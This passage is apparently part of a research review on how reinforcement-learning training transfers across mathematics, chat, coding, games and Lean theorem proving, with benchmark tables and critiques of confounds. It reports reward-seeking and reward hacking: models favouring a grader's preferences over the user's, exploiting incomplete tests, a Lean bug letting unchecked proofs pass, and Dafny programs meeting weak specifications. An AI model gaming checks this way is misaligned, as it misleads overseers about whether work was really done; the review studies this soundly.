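| Qwen3-8B-Base (Yin) | MATH | 32.9 → 87.2 | 43.1 → 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (Yin) | MATH | 54.9 → 56.7 | 51.4 → 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base (Li) | Competition problems | 70.1 → 82.0 | 64.8 → 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base (Li) | Countdown | 70.1 → 23.8 | 64.8 → 35.4 |
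| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Li) | Competition problems | 82.9 → 78.1 | 62.8 → 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Li) | Countdown | 82.9 → 79.9 | 62.8 → 61.2 |

Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, show the largest gains and losses. Models that were already instruction-tuned changed by −9 to +5 points. A base model often fails because it rambles, stops in the wrong place or presents its program in a form that the test can't run. Almost any training can fix these failures, but narrow training can also cause them.

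Li and colleagues conclude that mathematics training helps with puzzles but impairs coding, although their coding results are mixed. After training on competition problems, the base model gained 12 points on HumanEval and lost 26 on MBPP. Both benchmarks involve writing short Python functions, so a real change in programming skill is unlikely to have moved the scores so far in opposite directions. The prompts may explain the difference, since they included three solved examples for MBPP and none for HumanEval.

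Another of their experiments shows how much the prompt can matter. They trained the base model on knights and knaves and tested it on MBPP with different prompt formats. It scored 51.8% with the format used in training, 64.4% with Qwen's usual format and 3.0% with a plain prompt. The untrained model had scored 64.8%, so the 13-point loss seen with the training format almost disappeared with Qwen's usual one.

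Countdown answers are always short arithmetic expressions, which may be why training on them alone hurt the base model's coding so much. Mixing in competition problems brought its scores back to 66.5% on HumanEval and 62.0% on MBPP.

The benefit to puzzles is uncertain for the same reason. Training on competition problems raised the base model's score on a set of logic-grid puzzles from 0.3% to 21.5%, but training on programs raised it to 31.2%, almost exactly the instruction-tuned model's score before any of this training. The instruction-tuned model's results are better evidence. The same mathematics training raised its accuracy on knights-and-knaves puzzles from 10.1% to 25.0%, though its score on the grid puzzles fell by about two points.

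*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about code. It compares 18 released models with the models they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks. Models trained only on mathematics gained an average of 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming. Those trained only on code gained 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. Hu and colleagues infer that the two fields share structured patterns of reasoning.

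It would be odd, though, for a skill to help more outside the field where the model learned it. Three of the five code-trained models started from versions of Qwen2.5-Coder without instruction tuning, and two of these three gained 25 and 30 points in programming. The other two code-trained models changed by +4.6 and −1.9 points. A lot of the average gain therefore probably comes from repaired formatting.

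Hu and colleagues also trained their own models on 40,000 problems from a single field, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already reasoned at length. Training on mathematics also improved programming, which is better evidence of transfer because this model had less to learn about presenting answers. Its average across programming and knowledge questions still fell by 1.8 points because it did worse on the knowledge questions. The gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere widened during training, then levelled off.

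The 10.9-point gain that Huan and colleagues found on LiveCodeBench is stronger evidence that mathematics training improves coding than most of the HumanEval results, because contest problems demand much more than a readable function. However, that model was also a base model, and the experiment did not include a comparison run with training unrelated to mathematics.

### The same gain from chat prompts

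Yin and colleagues ran that kind of comparison, training a model in three ways with the same algorithm and settings. The first used 5,000 MATH problems, with rewards determined by an answer key. The second used 5,000 ordinary chat prompts, such as a request for affordable hotels in Hong Kong, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored each response without a reference answer. The third used the MATH problems with the reward model.

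| Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Before | Mathematics, answer key | Mathematics, reward model | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| MBPP | 44.1 | 61.1 | 57.6 | 56.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training raised the HumanEval score by 24.4 points and chat training raised it by 23.8, a difference of one problem out of 164. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, so chat training should have raised the score much less if mathematical skill had produced the gain. The gain must have come from something else that both kinds of training provided.

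Much of the improvement in coding scores probably came from learning to give a complete answer in a usable form. The 4B model's HumanEval score dropped to 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics problems, then reached 81.1% after five. The model could not have forgotten how to program and relearned it from mathematics, so Yin and colleagues attribute these early swings mostly to response format. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started well below the 4B model, at 32.9%, but reached 87.2% after training on mathematics and 90.2% after training on chat. Many of its MBPP programs contained written-out codes for line breaks instead of line breaks. Correcting these automatically raised its MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1% before any training.

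The HumanEval gain nearly disappeared when the starting model could already follow instructions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 54.9% to 56.7% with either kind of training.

Prompts and settings also affect mathematics scores. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.6% on MATH-500 in this experiment before training. In Yang and colleagues' training logs, the same model scored 36% to 42% at the start and no more than 66% at the end. The difference in test set-up therefore affected the score more than training did in either study.

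Yin and colleagues nevertheless argue that reasoning itself improved. They examined wrong answers on MATH-500 and found that only 1.8% of the base model's responses had sound reasoning but a badly formatted answer. However, this analysis covers mathematics, not programs, and it counts responses that got stuck repeating themselves as reasoning errors. Better evidence comes from pass@32 on three years of AIME problems, which rose from 33.3% to 38.9% after training on mathematics prompts and to 36.7% after training on chat prompts. Some of the improvement in mathematics may well be real with either kind of prompt.

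The chat comparison is an imperfect control because about 24% of the prompts concerned technology and computing, so the model may have practised programming directly. Yin and colleagues also suggest that a good reward model may recognise sound reasoning. Mathematical skill could still have contributed to programming in the version trained on mathematics, but a rise in HumanEval alone does not show this.

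On MBPP, training on mathematics with an answer key beat training on chat by 4.7, 2.0 and 5.0 points across the three starting models. When the reward model scored both kinds of prompt, mathematics led by 1.2, 2.7 and 2.8 points. On the first and third models, part of the advantage therefore seems to have come from the answer key rather than the subject. With one run per condition and 399 problems, the rest of the advantage could be chance.

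Training on games can produce similar gains. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games that show the board as a grid of text symbols. They trained one separate version on 100 mathematics problems and another on 100 programming problems, then tested all three versions and the untrained model on the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym. The untrained model scored 56.0%, compared with 59.0% after training on programming, 62.3% after mathematics and 63.5% after games.

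Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that training on games can transfer better than training on mathematics or code. However, the lead over mathematics is small, and each version comes from a single training run. The version trained on mathematics was ahead when answers were limited to 2,000 or 8,000 tokens instead of about 32,000.

Game training also cut the share of answers that hit the token limit from 22.6% to 6.5%. Finishing more answers could account for much of the 7.4-point gain over the untrained model. The gain disappeared on tests less similar to Reasoning Gym. Accuracy on recent mathematics competitions was 78.6% before training and 78.4% after, and two tests of repairing real software showed no reliable change.

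### Knowledge and open-ended requests

Evidence that mathematics training helps with knowledge-heavy questions is weaker still. In Hu and colleagues' study, released models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on questions about medicine, law, finance and facts in tables. The small model that the researchers themselves trained on mathematics got clearly worse at these questions.

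They argue that such tasks lack a common pattern of reasoning. That is plausible, but some of the scores are too low to measure knowledge. On PubMedQA, a medical test with three possible answers per question, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 3.3% and a version trained on financial questions scored 1.3%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so both models were evidently failing to answer in the expected form.

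Results on GPQA differ widely between studies. Mathematics training raised the score by 15.1 points for Huan and colleagues' 14B model and left it at 43.4% for Yin and colleagues' 4B model. Yang and colleagues used the same 4B model and saw a rise from 10.7% to 19.6%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Scores are also noisy, as two runs of one recipe in Yin and colleagues' study differed by 4 points.

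For open-ended requests, the choice of reward matters more. On AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for length. Training on mathematics with an answer key raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 4.3% to 29.9%, while chat training raised it to 61.2%. Some of the gain from mathematics training came from the model learning to end its responses. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, 25.6% of the base model's responses reached the token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training.

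Most of the apparent transfer also disappears here when training starts from an instruction-tuned model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 20.8% to 23.3% on AlpacaEval 2 after training on mathematics with an answer key, and to 35.1% after training on chat with scores from the reward model. The reward model and the judge may score the same features of a response highly, but a second judge from another company also ranked the chat-trained Qwen model well ahead.

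### The order of training

A developer who wants a model to do well in several fields can train it on them together or one after another. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the order mattered a great deal for mathematics and science.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| That field alone | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

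Training on mathematics after science lowered the model's GPQA score by 12.9 points, nearly half of what science training had added. Yang and colleagues describe this as interference with its scientific reasoning. It could also be a change in answer format, since they trained on multiple-choice science questions and 25.4% is about what guessing would score. A model trained to write numerical answers might no longer pick a letter.

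Training on several fields together avoided the worst losses. A model trained on a mix of mathematics, science and knights-and-knaves puzzles scored 80.4% on mathematics, 40.0% on science and 95.4% on the puzzles. When it trained on science, then mathematics, then the puzzles, it scored 78.2%, 27.0% and 63.8% on the same tests. Li and colleagues also got their best overall average, 56.6%, by mixing mathematics, code and puzzles, compared with 50.9% for the best pair of fields, but puzzle scores were higher without mathematics in the mix.

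### Reward-seeking as a transferred habit

Unwanted habits can carry over between tasks, just as skills can. A model trained against many different checkers might learn to work out what each one rewards and produce that, even when the user wants something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and on the training problems it can look exactly like doing the task well.

Varied training might encourage reward-seeking because habits that work on many kinds of task can be reinforced more often. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can benefit from at most 100 updates, while a habit that works on all ten can benefit from all 1,000. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this argument about widely applicable patterns of thought. The argument applies equally to useful habits, such as checking one's work, so the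 variety that helps good reasoning spread could help reward-seeking spread too.

*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy mathematical model of the idea. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate. The boundary beyond which it dominates is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

Measuring reward-seeking is difficult because users and graders usually want the same thing. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts writing them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user prefers them too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations by fine-tuning the model on invented documents in which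 the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants another, then checking whose preference the model follows.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more often, which suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking. But the later versions had more training, so the comparison does not test whether the variety of environments was the cause. Testing that would require runs with the same amount of computation and different numbers of environments.

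## Writing programs: learning from execution

Training on mathematics sometimes improves a model's programming, but a model can also learn programming directly, because a computer can run the programs it writes. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, counting repeated numbers once. Its first program sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item. For 3, 5, 8 it correctly returns 5, but for 3, 8, 8 it returns 8 instead of 3. The test software adds the failed test to the prompt, and the model writes a second version that removes duplicates before sorting. The loop ends when a version passes or the model runs out of attempts.

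A test run can show whether the program passed, the line where it stopped, and what went wrong. The fault is described by an error message, or by the input together with the expected and actual outputs. A crash usually produces all three kinds of information. A wrong output comes without a line number because the program ran to the end, so the model has to work out which line is at fault.

This may help explain a pattern that *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) found in seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong output. A misspelled name is also easier to fix than a flawed method, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of being told where the error is.

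### Repair or a fresh start

Each repair takes another call to the model, which could instead be used to resample, meaning to write a new program from scratch. A fair test therefore compares repair with resampling using the same amount of compute for each.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with sampling new ones, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, all since superseded. On 300 programming problems from the APPS collection, GPT-4 solved 5% more problems by writing 10 programs and repairing each failure once than by resampling. With two initial programs and 10 repairs of each, it solved 3% fewer. Explaining the fault seemed to be the weak point. When human programmers wrote the explanations instead of GPT-4, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

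*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of seeing the failed program from that of seeing the test results. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder had up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests.

| Problems solved (%) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
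| Retries with the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Retries with the failed program and the test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an explanation of the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, repair from test results seems to add 12.2 points to the first program's score, but it scores 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts. The test results made no significant difference compared with the bare notice, though 378 problems may be too few to detect a small effect.

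Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Adding solved examples of other problems to the prompt made no significant difference, so prompt length is probably not the cause.

Across six model versions from two families, the loss from anchoring was smaller for models that wrote better first programs. Part of this trend arises because weaker models have more failures to retry. As a share of the problems each model failed at first, the loss was 17% for the weakest model, 11% to 18% for the next four and 7% for the strongest.

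İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied harder cases using three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment covered 290 model-problem pairs in which eight earlier programs by the model had failed the basic tests. The model then had four more attempts with each of five prompts.

| Added to the problem statement | Pairs solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
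| Failed program and the tests it failed | 26 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

When the prompt included the failed program, real test results helped significantly more than generic advice in the same layout, but they only brought the model back to the success rate it had with fresh attempts. The benefit may be fragile, since it reversed in a smaller sample of 60 other pairs. The choice of problems also put resampling at a disadvantage, because ordinary samples had already failed eight times on each one.

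Repair looks better for larger models. Arimbur compared it with resampling on HumanEval, allowing five attempts. Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% of the problems with repair and 79.9% with resampling. Repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B, at 93.3% compared with 90.9%, and for Llama 4 Scout, at 89.6% compared with 86.0%. Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% with both methods. For the 70B model, the difference between the methods is four problems. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of repair, because the models always chose the most probable token when repairing but sampled at random when starting afresh.

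Arimbur reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling, but repair stopped at the first success, while resampling always drew five programs. By the published counts, repair took 236 calls to Llama 3.3 70B and resampling took 820, an average of about 475 and 280 tokens per call, respectively. In Verma's experiment, where both methods stopped at the first success, resampling produced the fewest tokens at every model size.

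### Training a model to use test results

Most of these models had no specific training in repair. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to teach repair to Llama 3.1 models. The model trained on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, and had three attempts at each. If its program failed the public tests, it saw the results. The reward was 1 if the final program passed all the public and private tests and −1 if it failed any, with a penalty of 0.2 for responses without valid code. The model never saw the private tests, so it could not earn the reward by copying expected outputs into its next program.

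The table gives the share of problems solved within a budget of three programs. The first figure in each cell is for independent attempts and the second for attempts with feedback.

| Model | CodeContests (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 11.8 / 10.5 | 65.3 / 63.9 | 58.3 / 60.5 |
| 8B, after | 9.7 / 16.0 | 67.5 / 69.5 | 57.0 / 63.1 |
| 70B, before | 26.2 / 27.4 | 73.2 / 75.0 | 66.9 / 70.2 |
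| 70B, after | 30.3 / 40.1 | 78.6 / 80.4 | 67.6 / 72.2 |

On CodeContests, feedback gave the 70B model an advantage of 1.2 points before training and 9.8 points after. Fine-tuning the same model on successful repair conversations did not raise its test score, which fits the earlier evidence that imitating corrections fails.

The trained models changed their programs more between attempts, while the untrained ones often repeated the same program. The researchers tested whether the models used the content of the feedback by replacing it with results from an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer errors. But their chance of solving a problem at least once in 10 runs fell only slightly, so part of the gain came from trying more varied programs.

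The skill carried over only partly to the easier benchmarks. On HumanEval+, the 70B model's advantage from feedback was 1.8 points both before and after training, so its higher score there reflects better programming in general. The 8B model did gain from feedback on both benchmarks.

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that a model can learn to repair its code without reinforcement learning over several attempts. Whatever the model has already written, its next program can still be correct, so each attempt can have its own target. Their method, μCode, trains a verifier on test results and uses it to pick the best program collected for each problem. It then fine-tunes the model to write that program after any history of failed attempts.

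Training on 374 MBPP problems had mixed results. An 8B model's score rose from 58.9% to 62.3% on the MBPP test set but fell from 60.4% to 57.9% on HumanEval. A 1B model's score fell by a point on MBPP and rose from 29.3% to 35.4% on HumanEval. A correct program is always one step away, but anchoring on earlier attempts can make a model less likely to write it.

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, used tests only during training. Their models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, later revised programs without seeing any test results. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass, the reward is

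$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + \gamma r_1, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

This equals r₂ − 0.5r₁, so going from wrong to right earns 1, while staying right earns only 0.5. As with SCoRe's bonus, a model could earn more by failing at first, but again that does not seem to have happened. After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's first programs passed on 45.0% of MBPP problems, and its revised programs on 54.2%. Before training, with three examples in the prompt, the figures were 43.8% and 44.6%.

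On HumanEval, which none of these models had trained on, revision added 5.5 points for a Llama model and 2.4 for a DeepSeek model. With imitation-based methods, revision changed the models' scores by between −4.3 and +2.5 points, so the advantage on unfamiliar problems was clear only for Llama.

### A strict launch check

Execution can also decide which programs enter the training data, as the answer key does in STaR. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much the strictness of this filter matters. Their main task came from GameCraft-Bench, in which a model reads a one-paragraph brief and writes a complete game for the Godot engine, with settings, scenes and scripts that must all fit together. They avoided the benchmark's judge, a language model that looks at the running game, because replacing plain rectangles with ready-made images raised the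 judge's art score 1.8-fold with no change to the code.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 finished games from 10 genres. The model then wrote eight games for each of the same 111 briefs. A game passed the strict launch check only if it started and exited normally, with no unreadable scripts or missing files. The researchers added up to two passing games per brief to the finished ones and trained the base model again on the enlarged set. They ran three such rounds. The test used 25 briefs from four other genres: horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter.

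| Training | Games that launch cleanly (%) | Briefs with a clean game in 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished games only | 8.8 | 84 |
| Round 1, 67 of the model's games | 13.6 | 88 |
| Round 2, 123 of the model's games | 30.9 | 100 |
| Round 3, 186 of the model's games | 42.2 | 100 |
| Round 1 with a lenient check, 67 games | 8.6 | 84 |
| 67 copies of finished games | 5.6 | 84 |

Across three random seeds, the final rate averaged 43.7%. An 8B model improved from 3.5% to 17.0% over three rounds.

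The lenient check only opened the project and closed it. It accepted 887 of the 888 games from the starting model, although only 73 of them passed the strict check. Of the 67 games in the lenient training set, 54 were broken. The two training sets were the same size, so the missing gain must be due to the quality of the games. But because the lenient check accepted almost everything, this comparison doesn't show how strict a check has to be to be useful.

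Later rounds also produced better training data. When the researchers trained on the same number of games as in round 1 but took them from a later version of the model, the launch rate was 22.4% instead of 13.6%.

The gains transferred to new kinds of game, but all the games used the same engine, Godot, and the same scripting language. Each of the 815 games that failed the strict check before round 1 contained code that the engine could not parse. Much of what transferred may therefore have been the ability to write valid Godot files. The experiment did not test other programming languages or other fields such as mathematics.

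Success in the table also means passing the check that selected the training data. A judge model that had no part in training separately assessed whether the games matched their briefs. The number that both launched and matched rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100, but launches increased faster. If both sets of figures describe the same games, the share of launching games that matched their brief fell from about 57% to 34%.

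The loop also did not clearly create a new ability. On four test briefs, the starting model produced no clean game in 32 attempts, while the final model succeeded on all four. With 512 more attempts at each brief, the starting model succeeded between 3 and 23 times per brief. One attempt by the final model was equivalent to 25 to 35 by the starting model, which Zhou and colleagues describe as greater efficiency.

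### The share of correct programs

To vary strictness more finely, Zhou and colleagues used introductory APPS problems, whose unit tests check what a program computes. After light fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B solved 20.4% of 470 test problems at the first attempt. They then trained it on 1,300 of its own programs, chosen in one of three ways. Training on programs that passed every test raised its score to 25.5%, and training on programs that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, raised it to 22.5%. Training on programs that were valid Python but failed at least one test left it at 20.3%.

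They then replaced some correct programs with incorrect ones, keeping the training problems and the number of programs fixed. The last column of the table shows what the gain would be if it were exactly proportional to the share of correct programs.

| Correct programs in the training set | Gain on test problems (points) | Proportional gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
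| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

These are averages over 23 training runs, and the fit is very close. A further experiment suggests that incorrect programs actively harm training rather than just taking the place of correct ones. Removing a quarter of the correct programs lowered the score by 0.9 points, while replacing them with incorrect ones lowered it by 2.2.

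The proportional rule doesn't cover every kind of incorrect program. It predicts no gain from programs that passed only some of the tests, since none of them was fully correct, but they added 2.1 points. A model can evidently still learn from a program that handles most cases.

Rejecting correct programs had almost no effect on the score in this setting. When the researchers hid three-quarters of the correct programs for each problem and filled the training set from the rest, the score changed by −0.03 points. A strict filter requires more sampling to find enough programs, but more sampling does not make up for a looser filter. Drawing 32 programs per problem instead of 8 added 1.6 points when only fully correct programs counted, but gave no reliable gain when partly correct programs also counted.

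With GRPO, false negatives seemed to do more harm than false positives, because the model receives a low reward for a correct program instead of just losing one training example. Both faulty verifiers had the same J, which measures how well a verifier separates right from wrong. At the end of training, 60.8% of the model's programs were correct with false negatives and 62.9% with false positives, compared with 69.6% when every verdict was right. The J/σ formula predicts this order when most programs are correct. On new problems, the difference between the two faulty verifiers could have been due to chance.

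### Absolute Zero

People supplied the problems in all these experiments. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model both invents the problems and solves them. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or infer the program.

The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to obtain the output. If the program works, the task enters the training pool. The solver earns a reward of 1 for a right answer. If it succeeds on a share *s* of its attempts at a task, the proposer earns

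$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that the solver gets right in seven. It receives no reward for tasks that are trivial or apparently impossible. The proposer therefore learns to write problems that are hard for the current solver but still solvable.

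Training only on tasks about programs raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a 7B base model and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as strong transfer of reasoning. As with training on mathematics, some of the increase may only reflect better-formatted answers.

The method needs no human-written training problems, but it still needs an external verifier. Python checks whether each proposed task is valid and computes its correct answer, so it can supply answers for an unlimited number of tasks. *Absolute Zero* describes it as a source of verifiable reward. The method also starts from a base model already trained on human-written text and code.

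In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested Python's two roles separately in a similar system. Their filter admitted a task only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy at predicting outputs rose from about 14% to 71% when Python checked the answers. It still reached 67% when the solver's reward depended only on how often its answers agreed with one another. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

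Without the filter, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays a number, so the solver learned little even from a true check of the answers. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is sufficient without the filter. Their second experiment, in a toy language where every program returns one definite whole number, qualifies this. There, true rewards prevented collapse without the filter but brought little improvement, while rewards for agreement lowered accuracy from 53% to 38% in one run and to 18% in another.

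Filtering for valid tasks doesn't guarantee useful ones. *R-Diverse* (2026) notes that self-play training systems often collapse after early gains, and traces part of the problem to tasks that look different but repeat the same reasoning.

### Incomplete tests

Even test suites written by people have gaps. If the tests for the second-largest number had included no list with repeated values, the faulty first program would have passed, and a training loop would have treated it as correct. HumanEval+ adds a median of 972 tests per problem to the few in HumanEval.

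İşcan's experiment shows how much a larger test suite can matter. When the models made fresh attempts, they found a program that passed the basic tests for 42 of the 290 pairs, but they found one that also passed the additional hidden tests for only 26. When the prompt included the failed program and its test results, the numbers were 35 and 26. The basic tests therefore overstated success by 62% in the first case and 35% in the second.

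The problem is worse where the model is weak. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 3% of incorrect ones. If half of the model's programs are correct, 97% of the accepted ones are correct. If only 5% of the model's programs are correct, the share falls to 64%. By the proportional rule from APPS, training on that 64% set would produce about two-thirds of the gain from a fully correct one. A loop that moves on to harder problems therefore needs better tests to keep the same share of its training data correct.

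In reinforcement learning, a model can also learn to exploit gaps in the tests, and hidden tests like those in RLEF don't help if they miss the same cases as the public tests.

### Coding agents

These experiments mostly concern short programs and small or older models. A coding agent, which works on software over many steps, can read related files, run a single test and print intermediate values. It can therefore locate or describe an error even when the original test did not. Starting again also wastes more work when an attempt takes hours and most of the existing code is right. Both differences favour repair, although anchoring could still affect an agent that keeps a long history of its failed attempts.

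There is little direct evidence on how much execution feedback helps. Verma cites recent work with frontier models in which forbidding an agent to run code reduced accuracy only slightly and saved many tokens. That may mean only that strong models get many programs right without feedback. It doesn't show how useful feedback is when they fail.

Improvement over a first attempt can mislead here too. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 17.1 points from repair on HumanEval, the most of the seven models Arimbur tested. But its written reasoning sometimes prevented the test software from extracting its first program, so some of the repairs may have fixed only the format. Arimbur did not compare repair with resampling for either Gemini model. To measure what an agent gains from test results, researchers would need to compare its repairs with fresh attempts made on the same budget, scoring both on tests the agent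 had never seen.

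## Proving theorems: learning from a proof checker

Unlike a set of unit tests, a proof covers every case at once. A Lean proof usually consists of commands called tactics. Here is a failed attempt to prove that 2ab is never larger than a² + b²:

```lean
theorem sum_of_squares (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  linarith
```

The first line is the theorem, for all real numbers a and b, and the second is the proof. The tactic `linarith` assumes the opposite of the theorem and looks for a contradiction by scaling and adding known inequalities. Here it has no useful ones, so Lean rejects the proof with the message "linarith failed to find a contradiction". One repair supplies the missing fact, that the square of a − b can't be negative:

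```lean
theorem sum_of_squares (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

Expanding (a − b)² ≥ 0 gives a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0, which is the theorem rearranged. The tactic `nlinarith` extends `linarith` to handle products. `sq_nonneg` is a result from Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.

The message shows which step failed, but not which fact was missing. It is also very common. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) reports that it made up 22.6% of one model's errors on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems stated in Lean.

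### What a checked proof establishes

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks the finished proof only against the formal statement. That statement may not match the intended problem, which is one reason JURY-RL's proof system accepted some wrong answers.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks for such mismatches. Some came from Lean's arithmetic conventions. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula that looks right can have an unintended meaning. Other statements left out a condition or half of the question. In an early version of one problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

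The audit's automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems. For 398 of these, the checks proved that something was wrong, for example that the theorem was false. The audit counted 13 overlapping versions of the benchmarks, so neither figure is an error rate. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398, apparently because its files declare many facts as axioms.

Faulty statements can lower scores if they are unprovable and raise them if they are too weak. Two models solved none of 20 unprovable problems, but after Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the problems, one model solved three and the other solved two. An AI system called Aristotle solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős by proving a formal statement that was weaker than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until then.

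The software around the kernel can fail too. Before version 4.20, a bug let a tactic report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that models trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any such loophole that increases reward, but we can't tell from three proofs whether training had reinforced the use of this one.

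For training, a misstated theorem is less harmful than a wrong answer key, because a proof of it is still valid Lean. The greater danger is that a model learns to look for weak statements. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports this problem in a related setting. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier compares a program with a formal specification of what it should do. The share of programs earning the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of them satisfied a weak specification without doing the intended job. The verifier had made no mistakes, but the model could exploit errors in the specifications. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model retry after seeing the verifier's feedback. On the cleaned benchmark, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

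### How Goedel-Prover-V2 learned

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with formally checked proofs. According to Tan, the proof checker tested the model's attempts during training, so the model could learn from its successes and failures without human labels.

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe an open recipe based on the same idea. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters on checked proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose larger version has 671 billion parameters. They then added examples of repair, in which a model corrects a failed proof using Lean's error messages.

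The next step was to create problems of suitable difficulty. When the model failed to prove a theorem, the researchers used unproved intermediate claims from its attempt as new problems. They also added the negation of each claim, since the claim might be false. A general language model wrote easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The model had to write a complete proof for half of the training inputs and repair a failed one for the other half. The researchers used only problems that the model solved at least once but in no more than 75% of its attempts.

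Late in training, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose, but its success rate within 32 attempts fell, as in Yue and colleagues' work on informal mathematics. Lin and colleagues countered this by averaging the trained model's weights with those of the starting model, which restored some variety to its attempts.

The finished models learned a lot from a much larger prover, so their scores don't show how well a model could do if its only feedback were Lean's checks of its own proofs.

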